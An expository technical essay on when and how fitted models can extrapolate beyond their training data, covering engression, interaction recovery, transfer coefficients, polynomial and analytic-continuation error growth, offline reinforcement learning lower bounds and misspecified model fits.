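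Dong and Ma describe their theorem as the first to go beyond both linear models and bounded density ratios. They also remark that even two-layer neural networks have no guarantee outside the training support without further assumptions about the shift. The bent sines help explain why. A single ReLU unit can compute max(0, x − π), which is zero on the training window, so adding one to a network leaves the training error unchanged and lets us choose any slope beyond π.

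### Noise that reaches past the edge

Regression models usually add noise to the output, so that Y = g(X) + η. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) instead add noise to the input, so that Y = g(X + η). If g is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, this change makes it possible to learn values of g outside the training support from the data.

Suppose noise is added to each input x before g is applied, where g(x) = x³ and the training inputs lie between −2 and 2. The noise has median 0 and exceeds 1 in a tenth of cases. Because g is increasing, the median output at x is g(x), and a tenth of the outputs exceed g(x + 1). At x = 1 that upper level is 2³ = 8, which is also the median output at x = 2. Someone who knows neither g nor the noise can therefore work out from the training data that the noise exceeds 1 in a tenth of cases. At x = 2 the upper level is 27, which must equal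 g(3), although no training input was above 2.

If the noise had been added after the function, the upper level at x = 2 would have been 8 plus a constant, which gives no information about g(3). Least squares fails even when the noise is added before the function, because it estimates only the average output at each training input. Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, trains a neural network to reproduce the whole distribution of outputs at each input.

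Increasing functions do not have unique continuation as a class, since two of them can agree on [−2, 2] and be far apart at 3. But the *distribution* of outputs that each function produces together with the noise does continue uniquely. The class is no more restricted than before, but the data contain more than the values of one curve.

More noise can therefore also help, as Shen and Meinshausen point out. If the noise never exceeds 1.5, the data contain no information about g beyond 3.5, and without noise there is no extrapolation at all. Unbounded noise reaches every point in principle, but any finite sample contains few outputs from far beyond the edge. The argument also requires g to be monotone. If g were a sine, the outputs would not keep the order of the inputs, and the matching of levels would fail. For quadratic models, Shen and Meinshausen show that when noise is not added before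 the function is applied, engression falls back to a linear fit, which is a usable default but does not recover the true curve.

### Learning from one factor at a time

Experimenters often vary one factor and keep the others at a baseline, because testing all combinations costs too much. The training support is then a set of lines, one for each factor, and the queries are the combinations. A sum of one-variable functions extends to the combinations without difficulty. But even a simple interaction is invisible in such data. The functions

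x₁ + x₂ + c · x₁x₂

agree on both lines for every c, since the product is zero whenever either factor is zero. At x₁ = x₂ = 2, c = 0 gives 4 and c = 5 gives 24.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) uses noise inside the function to recover some interactions from single-factor data. Its model is a sum of one-variable functions plus interaction terms of the form g(β₁x₁ + … + β_p x_p + h(ε)), where ε is the noise and h is a function that transforms it.

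A case with g = exp shows why this can work. Suppose the median response is 1 with no treatment, 2 with the first treatment and 3 with the second. The two treatments together should give a median of 4 if their effects add, or 6 if they multiply, as they do when the treatments add up inside an exponential. The three medians fit both models. But suppose a tenth of the untreated responses exceed 1.5. If the noise is inside the exponential, the spread multiplies too, so a tenth of the responses to the first treatment exceed 3. If the noise is added at the end instead, a tenth exceed 2.5. The spread under a single treatment can therefore separate the two models before anyone has tried the treatments together.

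In their general theorem, Šola and colleagues prove that, under demanding conditions, the distributions on the lines determine the distribution at every combination of values within the observed ranges. The sum of the interaction terms must increase strictly with the noise. Every component must be analytic, and each g must be a sum of exponentials with polynomial coefficients, but not a plain polynomial. Different interactions must involve different sets of factors, and their noise functions must grow at different rates. Because plain polynomials are excluded, the theorem does not cover the most familiar interaction, the product x₁x₂. Their neural-network implementation does not enforce all the conditions, so the theorem does not directly guarantee its predictions.

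They tested the method on two collections of cancer-drug experiments, training on single drugs and predicting the effects of combinations. On the O'Neil data, with 11,856 single-drug measurements and 358,560 combination measurements, the method's mean squared error was 1.05, against 1.68 for an additive neural network and 2.52 for an ordinary one. On ALMANAC, a much larger collection, the additive network did better, with an error of 0.73 against the method's 0.82. These errors are in units of the variance of the training outputs, so none of the predictions is very precise. A third test had eight tasks, each of which was to predict the error rate of a small neural network from five of its settings, given 39 measurements that varied one setting at a time. The method had the lowest average error on seven of them, though its lead on one was negligible.

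The loss on ALMANAC shows that a richer class is not necessarily better. If interactions are weak, a model that cannot represent them avoids errors in estimating them.

### Recombining hidden factors

The same problem arises with images and other complex data, but there the relevant factors are hidden. In an image, these factors might be the objects in the scene and their positions, which an unknown function turns into pixels. An *additive decoder* assumes that this function produces a separate picture for each factor, or group of factors, and adds the pictures together. If we knew the factors, the arithmetic of the weather example would apply to every pixel. If a ball and a box can each be on the left or the right, we could compute the picture of one combination from pictures of the other three. The assumption fails when the ball hides part of the box, because the pixels are then no longer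 the sum of the two objects' separate pictures.

In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that other researchers have used additive and similar structures, and they try to avoid restricting the form of the function. They divide the hidden factors into a part c, which stays within the training support, and a part s, which may leave it, and assume the label depends only on c. A photograph of a cow on a beach has an unfamiliar s, the background, but a familiar c, the cow, so recovering c is enough to classify the photograph.

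Their two theorems differ in how much of the image s can change. If s can change every pixel, as a new camera angle does, c must have finitely many possible values, the classes must be clearly separated, and s must stay close to its training range. A cat seen from the side is still recognisable, but from behind it might be confused with another animal. If s affects only a limited set of pixels, it can be arbitrarily far from the training data, so the cow could be on the moon. Kong and colleagues say that no method works if all the factors leave the support, or if s also affects the label. Assuming that s doesn't affect the label therefore removes much of the difficulty of extrapolation.

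Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, look for a common condition behind results of this kind. In their framework, an observed attribute a, such as an experimental treatment, changes the distribution of hidden concepts, and the concepts generate the data. They compare each attribute with a reference a₀ through the difference

log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

which they call the attribute potential, with c now standing for the concepts. If two models produce the same data at every observed attribute, and some technical conditions hold, a transformation of the concepts turns the potentials of one model into those of the other. Yi and colleagues prove that the models also agree at an unseen attribute exactly when the same transformation matches their potentials there.

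The simplest way to ensure this is to make the unseen potential a combination of observed ones. Suppose every model in the class assigns a pair of treatments the sum of their separate potentials, up to a normalising constant. Models that agree on each treatment alone must then agree on the pair. This is the additive assumption again, applied to log-probabilities instead of outputs, and it fails in the same way if the treatments interact.

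### How this differs from No Free Lunch

The impossibility of extrapolating with all continuous functions resembles the *No Free Lunch* theorems, which Wolpert published in 1996, but those theorems assume that every way of assigning outputs to inputs is equally likely. Suppose there are three possible inputs with yes-or-no outputs, and we have seen the outputs for two of them. Among the assignments that fit what we saw, half give "yes" for the third input and half give "no". Every learning method is therefore right half the time on average on unseen inputs, however many inputs there are, so even interpolation is no better than guessing.

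Smoothness removes that problem. With 200 dots on [−π, π], the average gap is about 0.03. If the true function's slope is at most 1, then halfway across an average gap it can differ from the neighbouring values by at most about 0.016. The outputs can no longer vary independently, so the No Free Lunch argument does not apply. At 7.85, which is about 4.7 past the end of the interval, the same slope limit allows a deviation of up to 4.7.

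Aguilar and colleagues make this distinction with only two candidates, the sine and its degree-nine Taylor polynomial. Both are smooth and have short formulas. Their typical difference is 0.0016 on [−π, π], about 0.2% of the size of the sine, but about 230 on [π, 3π]. Restricting the class's complexity doesn't help as long as both candidates remain in it, and a class of two functions is the smallest that leaves anything to learn.

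These two functions differ slightly inside the window, so we could distinguish them with perfect measurements, and the difficulty of choosing between them comes from noise. But sin x and sin x + 10 · s(x), where s is the smooth function from earlier in this section, agree exactly inside the window, so we could not distinguish them there even without noise. In either case, the class can contain the true function while the data leave its values outside the window undecided.

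Aguilar and colleagues also compare the remedies. Assuming more regularity avoids the No Free Lunch problem but doesn't rule out either of their two candidates. Extending the data a short way past the edge distinguishes the candidates but doesn't address No Free Lunch. How far the data must extend depends on how quickly the candidates diverge. At 0.1 beyond π, the difference between them, 10 · s(x), is still only 0.0005. If the class contains all smooth functions, it also contains a candidate that starts to diverge wherever the new data end.

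## How fast do errors grow away from the data when the class is right?

When realisability and unique continuation both hold, noiseless data from the whole support determine the true function at every input. With noise, the fitted function is slightly wrong on the training window. Its error elsewhere depends on how far apart two functions in the class can be outside the window when they nearly agree inside it. In some classes the error outside is no larger than the error inside, but in others it can be thousands of times larger or even unbounded.

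### The worst-case transfer coefficient

Wei and colleagues measure this growth with the *transfer coefficient*, the mean squared error on the test region divided by the mean squared error on the training region. Its value for a particular fit depends on the noise in that sample. The worst case, Γ, depends only on the class and the two regions. Write P for the training distribution, Q for the test distribution, and r for the residual f − f̂, the true function minus the fitted one. Then

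Γ = the largest value of E_Q[r(x)²] / E_P[r(x)²] over all nonzero r in the class

If the residual belongs to the class, the error on Q is at most Γ times the error on P.

For models that are linear in fixed features, Γ is easy to compute. Every function in such a class has the form wᵀφ(x), where w is a vector of weights. Squaring this and averaging over each distribution gives

E_P[r²] = wᵀBw, with B = E_P[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ]

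E_Q[r²] = wᵀAw, with A = E_Q[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ]

So Γ is the largest value of wᵀAw / wᵀBw. Substituting u = B^(1/2)w turns this ratio into uᵀB^(−1/2)AB^(−1/2)u / uᵀu, whose largest value is the largest eigenvalue of B^(−1/2)AB^(−1/2). This is also the largest λ for which Av = λBv has a nonzero solution v, called the largest *generalised eigenvalue* of A and B. This result is Proposition 3.3 of Wei and colleagues.

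The derivation needs B to be positive definite, which is the condition Christiansen and colleagues use to ensure unique continuation. Γ turns this yes-or-no condition into a matter of degree. If B is barely positive definite, the continuation is still unique, but Γ can be huge.

Both matrices depend only on the inputs, so we can compute Γ before measuring any outputs. Wei and colleagues estimate each matrix from 10,000 random inputs. When B is nearly singular, they stabilise the calculation by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to B. This lowers the computed Γ, which can then fall below the true value.

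The bound requires the residual to lie in the class, which Wei and colleagues name as its main limitation. If the true function is a weighted sum of the features, its difference from any fitted function is too, so the condition holds. If the true function lies outside the class, the residual has a part that A and B do not describe, and Γ does not bound that part.

*Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds* (Hay and Sharon, 2024) gives an earlier and looser measure, the "extrapolation condition number", for features that are orthogonal on the training region. It is the number of features times the largest mean square of any feature on the test region, divided by the smallest on the training region. Hay and Sharon point out that adding features can make this number worse. Enlarging the class can also raise Γ, and never lowers it, because the maximum is then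 taken over more functions. A larger class can therefore have greater worst-case error growth even when both the larger and the smaller class contain the true function.

### A wave seen through a narrow window

Take the waves a₁ sin x + a₂ cos x again, with n training inputs spread uniformly over [−a, a] and independent noise of variance σ² on each output. For large n, the variance of the least-squares prediction at x is

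(σ²/n) · φ(x)ᵀB⁻¹φ(x)

The factor after σ²/n is exactly Γ for a test distribution that always produces the input x. At x = π/2 the features are (1, 0). The matrix B is diagonal because the window is symmetric, so the factor is 1 divided by the mean of sin² over the window, which is

1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a)

For a = π this mean is 0.5, and the variance is 2σ²/n. For a = 0.1 it is about 0.0033, and the variance is about 300σ²/n. Someone with the narrow window needs 150 times as many readings to predict the top of the wave equally well.

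The narrow window is much worse because the cosine stays close to 1 there, while the sine only ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. The readings therefore determine the cosine's weight well and the sine's weight badly, and the prediction at π/2 depends entirely on the sine's weight. The extreme case is the pair of samples a thousandth of a unit apart. If they are at 0 and 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the second changes the prediction at π/2 by 10.

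The prediction variance is bounded, however, because the features repeat every 2π. With a = 0.1, it never exceeds about 300σ²/n. A straight line's prediction variance grows without bound as x moves away from the data. With inputs uniform on [−1, 1], it is (1 + 3x²)σ²/n, which is 4σ²/n at the edge of the window, 301σ²/n at x = 10, and about 30,000σ²/n at x = 100.

For test inputs spread over [π, 3π], Γ is 1 with the wide window and about 150 with the narrow one. If σ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the expected squared error inside the narrow window is 2σ²/n, or 0.00002, and multiplying by Γ gives an upper bound of about 0.003 for the test region. The expected error there is about half that, because noise does not always produce the worst possible residual.

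These figures measure error against the true function. People usually measure it against noisy held-out readings, which adds σ² = 0.01 however good the fit is. Multiplying that 0.01 alone by 150 gives 1.5, a useless bound for a wave of height 1, since predicting zero everywhere has a mean squared error of only 0.5. A tight guarantee from Γ therefore also requires an estimate of the noise.

### Sums of several waves

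Adding a second known frequency makes a narrow window far worse. Consider the function

2 sin x − sin 2x

Near zero the two terms almost cancel, leaving approximately x³. The function never exceeds 0.001 in size on [−0.1, 0.1], but it reaches 2.6 at x = 2π/3, about 2.09. Two sums of waves that differ by this function are therefore nearly indistinguishable on the window but far apart outside it. The function's squared value at 2π/3 is about 47 million times its mean square on the window, so the variance of a prediction at 2π/3 is at least 47 million times σ²/n.

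If the window covers a full period, the extra frequency adds very little error. With inputs uniform on [−π, π] and the frequencies 1, 2, …, K, the variance of the prediction is 2Kσ²/n at every x. The window has to be wide enough for the waves to get out of step, or the data can't separate them. Tidal components of nearly equal frequency take months to get out of step, which is why noise affected their estimated heights so strongly in the two-month test by Foreman and colleagues.

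The *Turán–Nazarov inequality* limits how much any such cancellation can hide. Each sine or cosine is a combination of two complex exponentials, with frequencies ω and −ω. For a sum p of k exponentials with different real frequencies, an interval I, and a part E of that interval,

max of |p| on I ≤ (C|I|/|E|)^(k−1) · max of |p| on E

where |I| and |E| are lengths and C is a constant that does not depend on the frequencies. According to *Norming Sets and Related Remez-type Inequalities* (2013), Turán first proved a version for whole-number frequencies when E is an interval, and Nazarov proved the general form. Friedland (2026), in *A Disk-Growth Remez Principle and a Modular Proof of the Measurable Turán-Nazarov*, gives a new proof and notes that the exponent k − 1 is the best possible. If the terms can also grow or decay, the bound has a further factor, which rises exponentially with the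 length of I times the fastest rate of growth or decay.

The exponent comes from the cancellation. A sum of k exponentials can vanish at a point to order at most k − 1, so near that point it can be as flat as x^(k−1) but no flatter. The example above has four exponentials and behaves like x³ near that point.

The inequality can be very loose. *Inequalities for exponential sums* (2016) quotes a version for intervals with 2e in place of C and k in place of k − 1. With four exponentials and the window [−0.1, 0.1], this version allows growth by a factor of about 13 million at the point 2π/3, while the function above grows by a factor of about 2,600.

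Wei and colleagues use the Turán–Nazarov inequality to bound Γ for random Fourier features with one input variable. The inequality concerns maxima and Γ concerns averages, so they first show that a sum with a large maximum on the training window also has a large average there. They apply the inequality to the set of points where the sum is small compared with its maximum. If "small" is defined strictly enough, this set covers at most half of the window, because otherwise the inequality would imply a maximum below the actual one. The sum is not small on the rest of the window, which is at least half of it, and this gives a lower bound on the average. The set may consist of many separate pieces, so this step needs Nazarov's version of the inequality and not just Turán's.

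The result is

Γ ≤ (C|I|/|P|)^(2(k−1))

where |P| is the width of the training window, I is the smallest interval containing both regions, and C is a larger constant than before. As the test region moves away, |I| grows in proportion to the distance, so the bound grows as a power of the distance and not exponentially. But the power is enormous for realistic models. With 100 random frequencies, k can be 200, which makes the exponent 398.

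They also prove a second bound, which does not depend on the distance between the training and test regions. Shifting an interval multiplies each exponential by a number of modulus 1, which leaves the eigenvalues of the exponentials' covariance matrix unchanged. Γ is therefore at most the largest eigenvalue of that matrix on the test region divided by the smallest on the training region. For the single wave with the narrow window, this bound is 150, the exact value of Γ. With many frequencies, the smallest eigenvalue may be so close to zero that the bound is too large to be useful.

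### Polynomials

Waves stay bounded, so their errors can grow only because a cancellation inside the window ends outside it. In a polynomial the individual terms grow as well. The worst case is the Chebyshev polynomial T_d, which stays between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1] and outside that interval is at least as large as any other polynomial of degree d with the same property. For x > 1,

T_d(x) = ½[(x + √(x² − 1))^d + (x − √(x² − 1))^d]

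At x = 2 the first bracket is 2 + √3, about 3.73, so each extra degree multiplies the value by nearly four. T₅(2) is 362 and T₉(2) is 70,226. Suppose the truth is a polynomial of degree nine, and a fitted polynomial of the same degree is within 0.001 of it everywhere on [−1, 1]. At x = 2, the fitted polynomial can be wrong by 70. The error grows much less closer to the window, and at x = 1.1 it is at most 0.027.

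Gaps in the training region do not make this worst case worse. *Remez's inequality* covers polynomials that stay between −1 and 1 on some part of an interval, however that part is arranged. If the part fills two thirds of the interval, a polynomial of degree five stays between −362 and 362 on the whole interval. This matches the earlier figure because [−1, 1] fills two thirds of [−1, 2], and a single block at one end is the worst arrangement.

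Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, prove a more general result for average errors in any number of dimensions. When the test distribution extends outside the training support, the earlier limit κ on the test density divided by the training density does not exist. For polynomials of degree d, a limit on the inverse ratio, the training density divided by the test density, is enough if the test distribution is log-concave, which includes Gaussians and uniform distributions on intervals and boxes. This is because a low-degree polynomial cannot be tiny on a sizeable part of such a distribution and large on most of the rest.

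If the two regions do not overlap, they connect them through a third distribution that covers both. For example, to get from [0, 1] to [2, 3] they use the uniform distribution on [0, 3]. Wei and colleagues state the resulting *volume bound* for rectangular regions as

Γ ≤ (2d)^(2d) · ρ_Q · ρ_P^(2d)

where ρ_P and ρ_Q are the volume of the smallest rectangle containing both regions, divided by the volumes of the training and test regions. The original theorem also has an unspecified constant raised to a power of the degree, which this version leaves out, so its numerical values need some caution.

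For these two intervals, ρ_P and ρ_Q are both 3. The table below compares the volume bound with the value of Γ computed from the feature covariances.

| Class | Γ | Volume bound |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 50 | 108 |
| Polynomials of degree 5 | about 1.4 billion | about 1.8 million billion |

The volume bound is about right for lines and a million times too high for degree five. It uses only the regions' volumes, while the eigenvalue calculation also uses their positions and shapes. Still, a Γ of 1.4 billion means that the typical error can grow by a factor of about 37,000 over a gap as wide as the training window, even though the class contains the true function.

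These results also depend on the inputs being continuous. Kalavasis and colleagues give an example in which inputs can only be −1 or 1. If every training input has x₁ = −1, the degree-one function x₁ + 1 is zero on all the training data and 2 everywhere else, so the data do not determine the function elsewhere and no finite Γ exists.

### Functions that are only known to be analytic

Analytic functions, which include the polynomials of every degree, the sine and the exponential, have a unique continuation from any interval. But Γ grows without limit as the degree of a polynomial rises, so no finite Γ exists for the whole class. For example, T₂₉ multiplied by 10⁻¹⁶ is too small to detect on [−1, 1] at ordinary computer precision, yet it exceeds 1 at x = 2. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that, in general, knowing an analytic function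 to within any positive error ε on one set places no limit on its value at a point outside that set.

To get a guarantee, we have to assume something more, and the usual assumption is that the function stays bounded in some region of the complex plane. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, take equally spaced samples on [−1, 1], each wrong by at most ε. They assume that the function is analytic and bounded inside an ellipse with foci at −1 and 1, whose two semi-axes add up to a number ρ. For x > 1 inside the ellipse, they show that a least-squares polynomial of the right degree has an error of about

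ε^α(x), with α(x) = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1)) / log ρ

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that grows near the edge of the ellipse.

The rate comes from choosing the degree M to balance two errors. The part of the function that a polynomial of degree M misses shrinks like ((x + √(x² − 1))/ρ)^M, while the effect of the sample errors grows like ε(x + √(x² − 1))^M, which is Chebyshev growth again. The total error is close to its smallest when the two are about equal, which happens when ρ^M = 1/ε. Substituting that M gives the formula.

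Demanet and Townsend's example is 1/(1 + x²), which is smooth on the whole real line but infinite at the imaginary points i and −i. The largest ellipse that avoids these points has ρ = 1 + √2, about 2.41. At x = 1.2, x + √(x² − 1) is about 1.86, so α = 1 − 0.622/0.881 = 0.29. Samples with about 16 correct digits therefore give fewer than 5 correct digits at 1.2, which is a tenth of the window's width past its edge. The best polynomial degree is about 40, and the theorem requires roughly 6,700 samples for a stable fit at that degree. At x = 1.4, α is 0.016, so only about a quarter of a digit is correct.

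The ellipse crosses the real axis at √2, about 1.414, where α reaches zero. The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth there, but the limit exists because the class also contains functions that become infinite just beyond √2. Someone who knew the function had the form 1/(c + x²) could work out c from a single exact reading and predict at any distance.

No method can avoid this loss. Demanet and Townsend construct a function in essentially the same class that stays below ε on [−1, 1] and grows outside it at the same rate as their error bound. The data could have come from either this function or the zero function, so every method, linear or not, must make an error of that order on at least one of them. Grabovsky and Hovsepyan (2019), in *Explicit power laws in analytic continuation problems via reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, confirm the exponent without the logarithmic factors and extend it to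 complex points inside the ellipse. They believe a power law of this kind holds for analytic continuation in general.

Beyond a certain number of samples, more data help only if the errors are random. If each reading can be wrong by ε in the worst possible way, a finer grid makes no difference. Independent random errors average out, so N readings reduce their effect by a factor of about √N, but the extrapolation error shrinks only as that reduced noise to the power α. At x = 1.2, one more correct digit takes about six million times as many readings, compared with 100 times as many for a wave of known frequency, wherever we predict.

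The shape of the region where the function is bounded matters even more than its size. Trefethen compares two shapes:

- Suppose we know the function to a given number of digits on a disk of radius 1, and it is bounded on a larger disk of radius R. The number of correct digits then falls gradually to zero at the outer edge, in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the centre. At radius √R half of them remain.
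- Suppose instead that we know the function on the end of a long strip that extends one unit to either side of the real axis, and it is bounded throughout the strip. The number of correct digits then falls by a factor of ten for every 1.47 units along the strip. To have 3 correct digits at a distance of 2π, one period of a sine, we would have to start with 45,000.

The strip is much harder because the function may have singularities just outside it along its whole length, about one unit from the path. Boundedness never makes the error outside the window proportional to ε, except in trivial cases where the region fills essentially the whole plane. Classes with finitely many fixed features and a finite Γ do have that property, so halving the error inside the window halves the bound outside.

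Entire functions, which are analytic on the whole complex plane, have no singularities to limit extrapolation to a fixed distance. Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar (2018), in *Stable Soft Extrapolation of Entire Functions*, study those whose size at distance |z| from the origin is at most e^(τ|z|), for a known constant τ. The sine satisfies this with τ = 1. In their setting, the samples are multiplied by a window that fades rapidly towards its edges, such as a bell curve. The distance over which extrapolation is possible then grows roughly as log(1/ε)/τ, so doubling the number of correct digits in the samples roughly doubles the range. The exponent of ε in the error falls from 1 near the data to 0 at the end of that range. They call the region beyond it "forbidden", since the samples provide essentially no information there.

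So how far we can predict from the same noisy sine-wave data depends on the class, even among classes that contain the true function and have unique continuation. If we know only that the function is entire and grows no faster than the sine, we can predict a limited distance ahead, and each extra unit of distance requires a fixed number of extra digits of precision in the data. If we know that it is a wave of frequency 1, the same error bound holds at every distance.

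### When each prediction becomes data for the next

So far, each function has been fitted to measured outputs. In *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns to choose actions that earn rewards, a method often fits one function, uses its predictions as training outputs for a second, and so on. Even a small growth in error at each stage can compound.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, study the *offline* version, in which the program has a fixed set of recorded data and cannot collect more. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *value* is the total reward it is expected to collect over H steps, where H is the *horizon*. The task is to estimate a given policy's value from records of single steps, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

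They make two favourable assumptions. First, for every policy and step, the expected future reward is exactly linear in d known features, so realisability holds in a very strong form. Second, the data cover all d directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. Since the feature vectors have length at most 1, the training covariance B is then the identity matrix divided by d, and Γ is at most d for any test distribution. With H = 1 the problem is ordinary regression, and least squares solves it with a modest number of samples.

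For longer horizons, they prove that any algorithm can need on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the value within a constant error with probability 0.9. With d = 20 features and H = 10 steps, that is about ten billion samples.

Their proof constructs a small problem with two actions and d/2 + 1 states at each step. The data include d/2 ordinary states from each step but never the remaining, special state. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features under the first action, divided by √(d/2). By linearity, its value is √(d/2) times the value of taking that action in an ordinary state. Taking the first action in any ordinary state leads to the next step's special state, so the action's value equals the value of that special state.

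The value therefore grows by a factor of √(d/2) with each step back from the last. With d = 20 the factor is about 3.2, and over 10 steps the value grows 100,000-fold. An average final reward of 0.00001 in the ordinary states then gives a value of 1 at the start, while an average of zero gives a value of 0. The final rewards are random, either +1 or −1, and all other rewards in the data are zero. To tell the two cases apart, an algorithm has to detect an average of 0.00001 in the final rewards, which takes about ten billion samples of them.

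The errors in a step-by-step fit grow in the same way. All the ordinary states of one step lead to the same special state of the next, so the error at that special state carries over to all of them, and averaging over them does not reduce it. The next extrapolation multiplies this shared error by √(d/2) again.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this problem. One is to have data close enough to what the policy itself would encounter that the product of the growth factors over all the steps stays small. The other is *policy completeness*, a stronger form of realisability. It requires the class to contain both the true value functions and the targets that the method computes from its own mistaken estimates, so if any linear function is used as the estimate for one step, the resulting target for the step before must also be exactly linear in the features. Earlier work by Chen and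 Jiang had shown that, with good coverage, completeness reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial in the horizon.

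## What does the fitted function become when the truth lies outside the class?

If the class does not contain the true function, the fitted function still converges as the sample grows, but to the best approximation in the class rather than to the true function. Some error therefore remains however much data we collect. When the class does contain the true function and Γ is finite, all the error comes from noise, and enough data from the training window will make it as small as we like.

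### The limit of the fit

Suppose each output is y = f(x) + η, where the noise η has mean zero and variance σ² at every input. For any function g in the class, the expected squared error on a reading from the training distribution P is

E[(y − g(x))²] = σ² + E_P[(f(x) − g(x))²]

The cross term disappears because the noise averages to zero. Since σ² is the same for every g, only the last term affects the choice. With unlimited data, least squares picks the g that minimises that term. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) describes this limit as the projection of f onto the class.

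The same thing happens with *maximum likelihood*, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If no parameter setting gives the true regression function, the estimate converges, under some conditions, to the setting with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. This is White's theorem as *Kullback-Leibler aggregation and misspecified generalized linear models* (2009) restates it for regression. The divergence is the average of log(p/q) under the true density p, where q is the model's density. It is zero if the two densities are the same and positive otherwise. With normally distributed noise of known variance, it equals E_P[(f − g)²]/(2σ²), so the limit is the same as for least squares. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Huber published the first fundamental result on wrong models in 1967.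 Akaike then connected it to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and White developed these ideas in 1982.

Bayesian methods, which use data to update a prior distribution over the parameters, have the same problem. Berk found in 1966 that when the model is wrong, the updated distribution concentrates on the parameters with the smallest divergence. A Bayesian who gives the true function no prior probability therefore becomes increasingly certain of the best approximation in the class.

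### A straight line fitted to a parabola

Take f(x) = x², inputs spread evenly over [0, 1], and the class of lines a + bx. The best line has errors that average to zero and are uncorrelated with x, which gives two equations:

a + b/2 = 1/3

a/2 + b/3 = 1/4

Their solution is b = 1 and a = −1/6, so the fitted line converges to x − 1/6. Its mean squared error on [0, 1] is 1/180, or a typical error of about 0.075. At x = 3 the line predicts 2.83, but the true value is 9.

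Two lines that agree on [0, 1] agree everywhere, so unique continuation holds here and only realisability fails. Rowan also fits a line to quadratic data, to show that a model's parameters can be identifiable (the data determine a single best setting of them) while its predictions are wrong. *Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* (2010) proves that, under some conditions, the data also determine a single best setting for misspecified generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression.

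The estimates can also be very precise. With 10,000 readings and noise of standard deviation 0.1, a 95% confidence interval for the line's value at x = 3 typically runs from about 2.81 to 2.86. With a million readings, it is ten times narrower. These figures come from a variance formula that remains valid when the model is wrong. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the formula in its account of Huber's work, and statistical software often labels the result "robust standard errors". They correctly measure how far an estimate is likely to be from its limit, but not how far that limit is from the truth.

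As with the lines fitted to the sine, the limit depends on where the data come from. If the inputs are spread evenly over a window with centre c and half-width h, the best line is

2cx − c² + h²/3

and the parabola exceeds it at x by (x − c)² − h²/3. On [0, 2], the limit is 2x − 2/3, which predicts 5.33 at x = 3. On the narrow window [0.45, 0.55], the typical error inside the window is only 0.00075, a hundred times smaller than on [0, 1]. But the prediction at x = 3 is 2.75, slightly worse than before.

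Changing how the inputs are distributed within [0, 1] also moves the line. If their density is 2x, the fitted line converges to 1.2x − 0.3, which predicts 3.3 at x = 3. For a class that contains the true function and has unique continuation, the same change would affect only how quickly the fit converges.

### Power laws and exponentials

Aguilar and colleagues tested a case in which the wrong class fits almost as well as the right one. The two true functions, x² and 4^(x−1), are equal at x = 1 and x = 2, and between those points they typically differ by about 7.5% of the size of x². The training data are 150 noisy samples from [1, 2], and the test region is [2, 10]. Aguilar and colleagues fitted both a power law (log-log) and an exponential (log-y) to data from each function, and reported the average error as a percentage of the true function's average size.

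| True function | Fitted class | Error on [1, 2] | Error on [2, 10] |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | Power law | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| x² | Exponential | 3.2% | above 9,999% |
| 4^(x−1) | Exponential | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | Power law | 3.1% | 99.8% |

The noise-free limits of the fits explain the large errors. The exponential fitted to x² converges to about 0.28e^(1.364x), which is close to 4^(x−1). It predicts about 236,000 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The power law fitted to 4^(x−1) converges to about 0.92x^2.016, which is close to x². It predicts 95 at x = 10, where the true value is 262,144. Each class therefore gives nearly the same function for both data sets, so the choice of class largely determines the prediction.

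The error of 99.8% is no better than the one above 9,999%, because a positive prediction that is too low can miss by at most 100% of the true value, while overestimates have no limit. Even the correct exponential class has an error of 12.8%, because small errors in the exponent grow quickly. An error of 0.01 in the coefficient of x changes the prediction at x = 10 by about 9%.

### A slightly wrong frequency

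With periodic functions, a slightly wrong class can predict well just outside the training window and then get steadily worse. Suppose the true function is sin x, but the features are sin 0.9x and cos 0.9x. On [−π, π], least squares converges to 0.938 sin 0.9x, with a typical error of 0.12. The two waves move out of step by 0.1 radians per unit of x, so at x = 29.8 the true value is −1 and the prediction is 0.93.

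Aguilar and colleagues tried the same frequency error with a neural network. The true function combined the sines of two inputs, partly as a sum and partly as a product. They trained on one full period of each input and tested on the next period. The root-mean-square error on the test inputs was 0.008 with the correct frequency, 0.258 with the 10% frequency error and 0.554 with raw inputs. Always predicting the average would have given an error of 0.369.

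This network can approximate many more functions than the linear class, but all of them repeat every 2π/0.9 = 6.98 units in each input. The training window is only 6.28 units wide, so no two training inputs have the same features, and the network can fit the true function there. One period later, its output lags behind the true function by 6.98 − 6.28 = 0.70 units in both inputs. For this true function, such a lag would produce an error of about 0.27, close to the measured 0.258. The same calculation gives errors of 0.13 when the frequency is off by 5% and 0.05 when it is off by 2%, which also match the measurements.

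Aguilar and colleagues call this degradation graceful, but they tested only the first period after the window. The lag grows by another 0.70 each period. After five periods it is 3.5, more than half a wavelength, and each predicted sine is nearly the negative of the true one.

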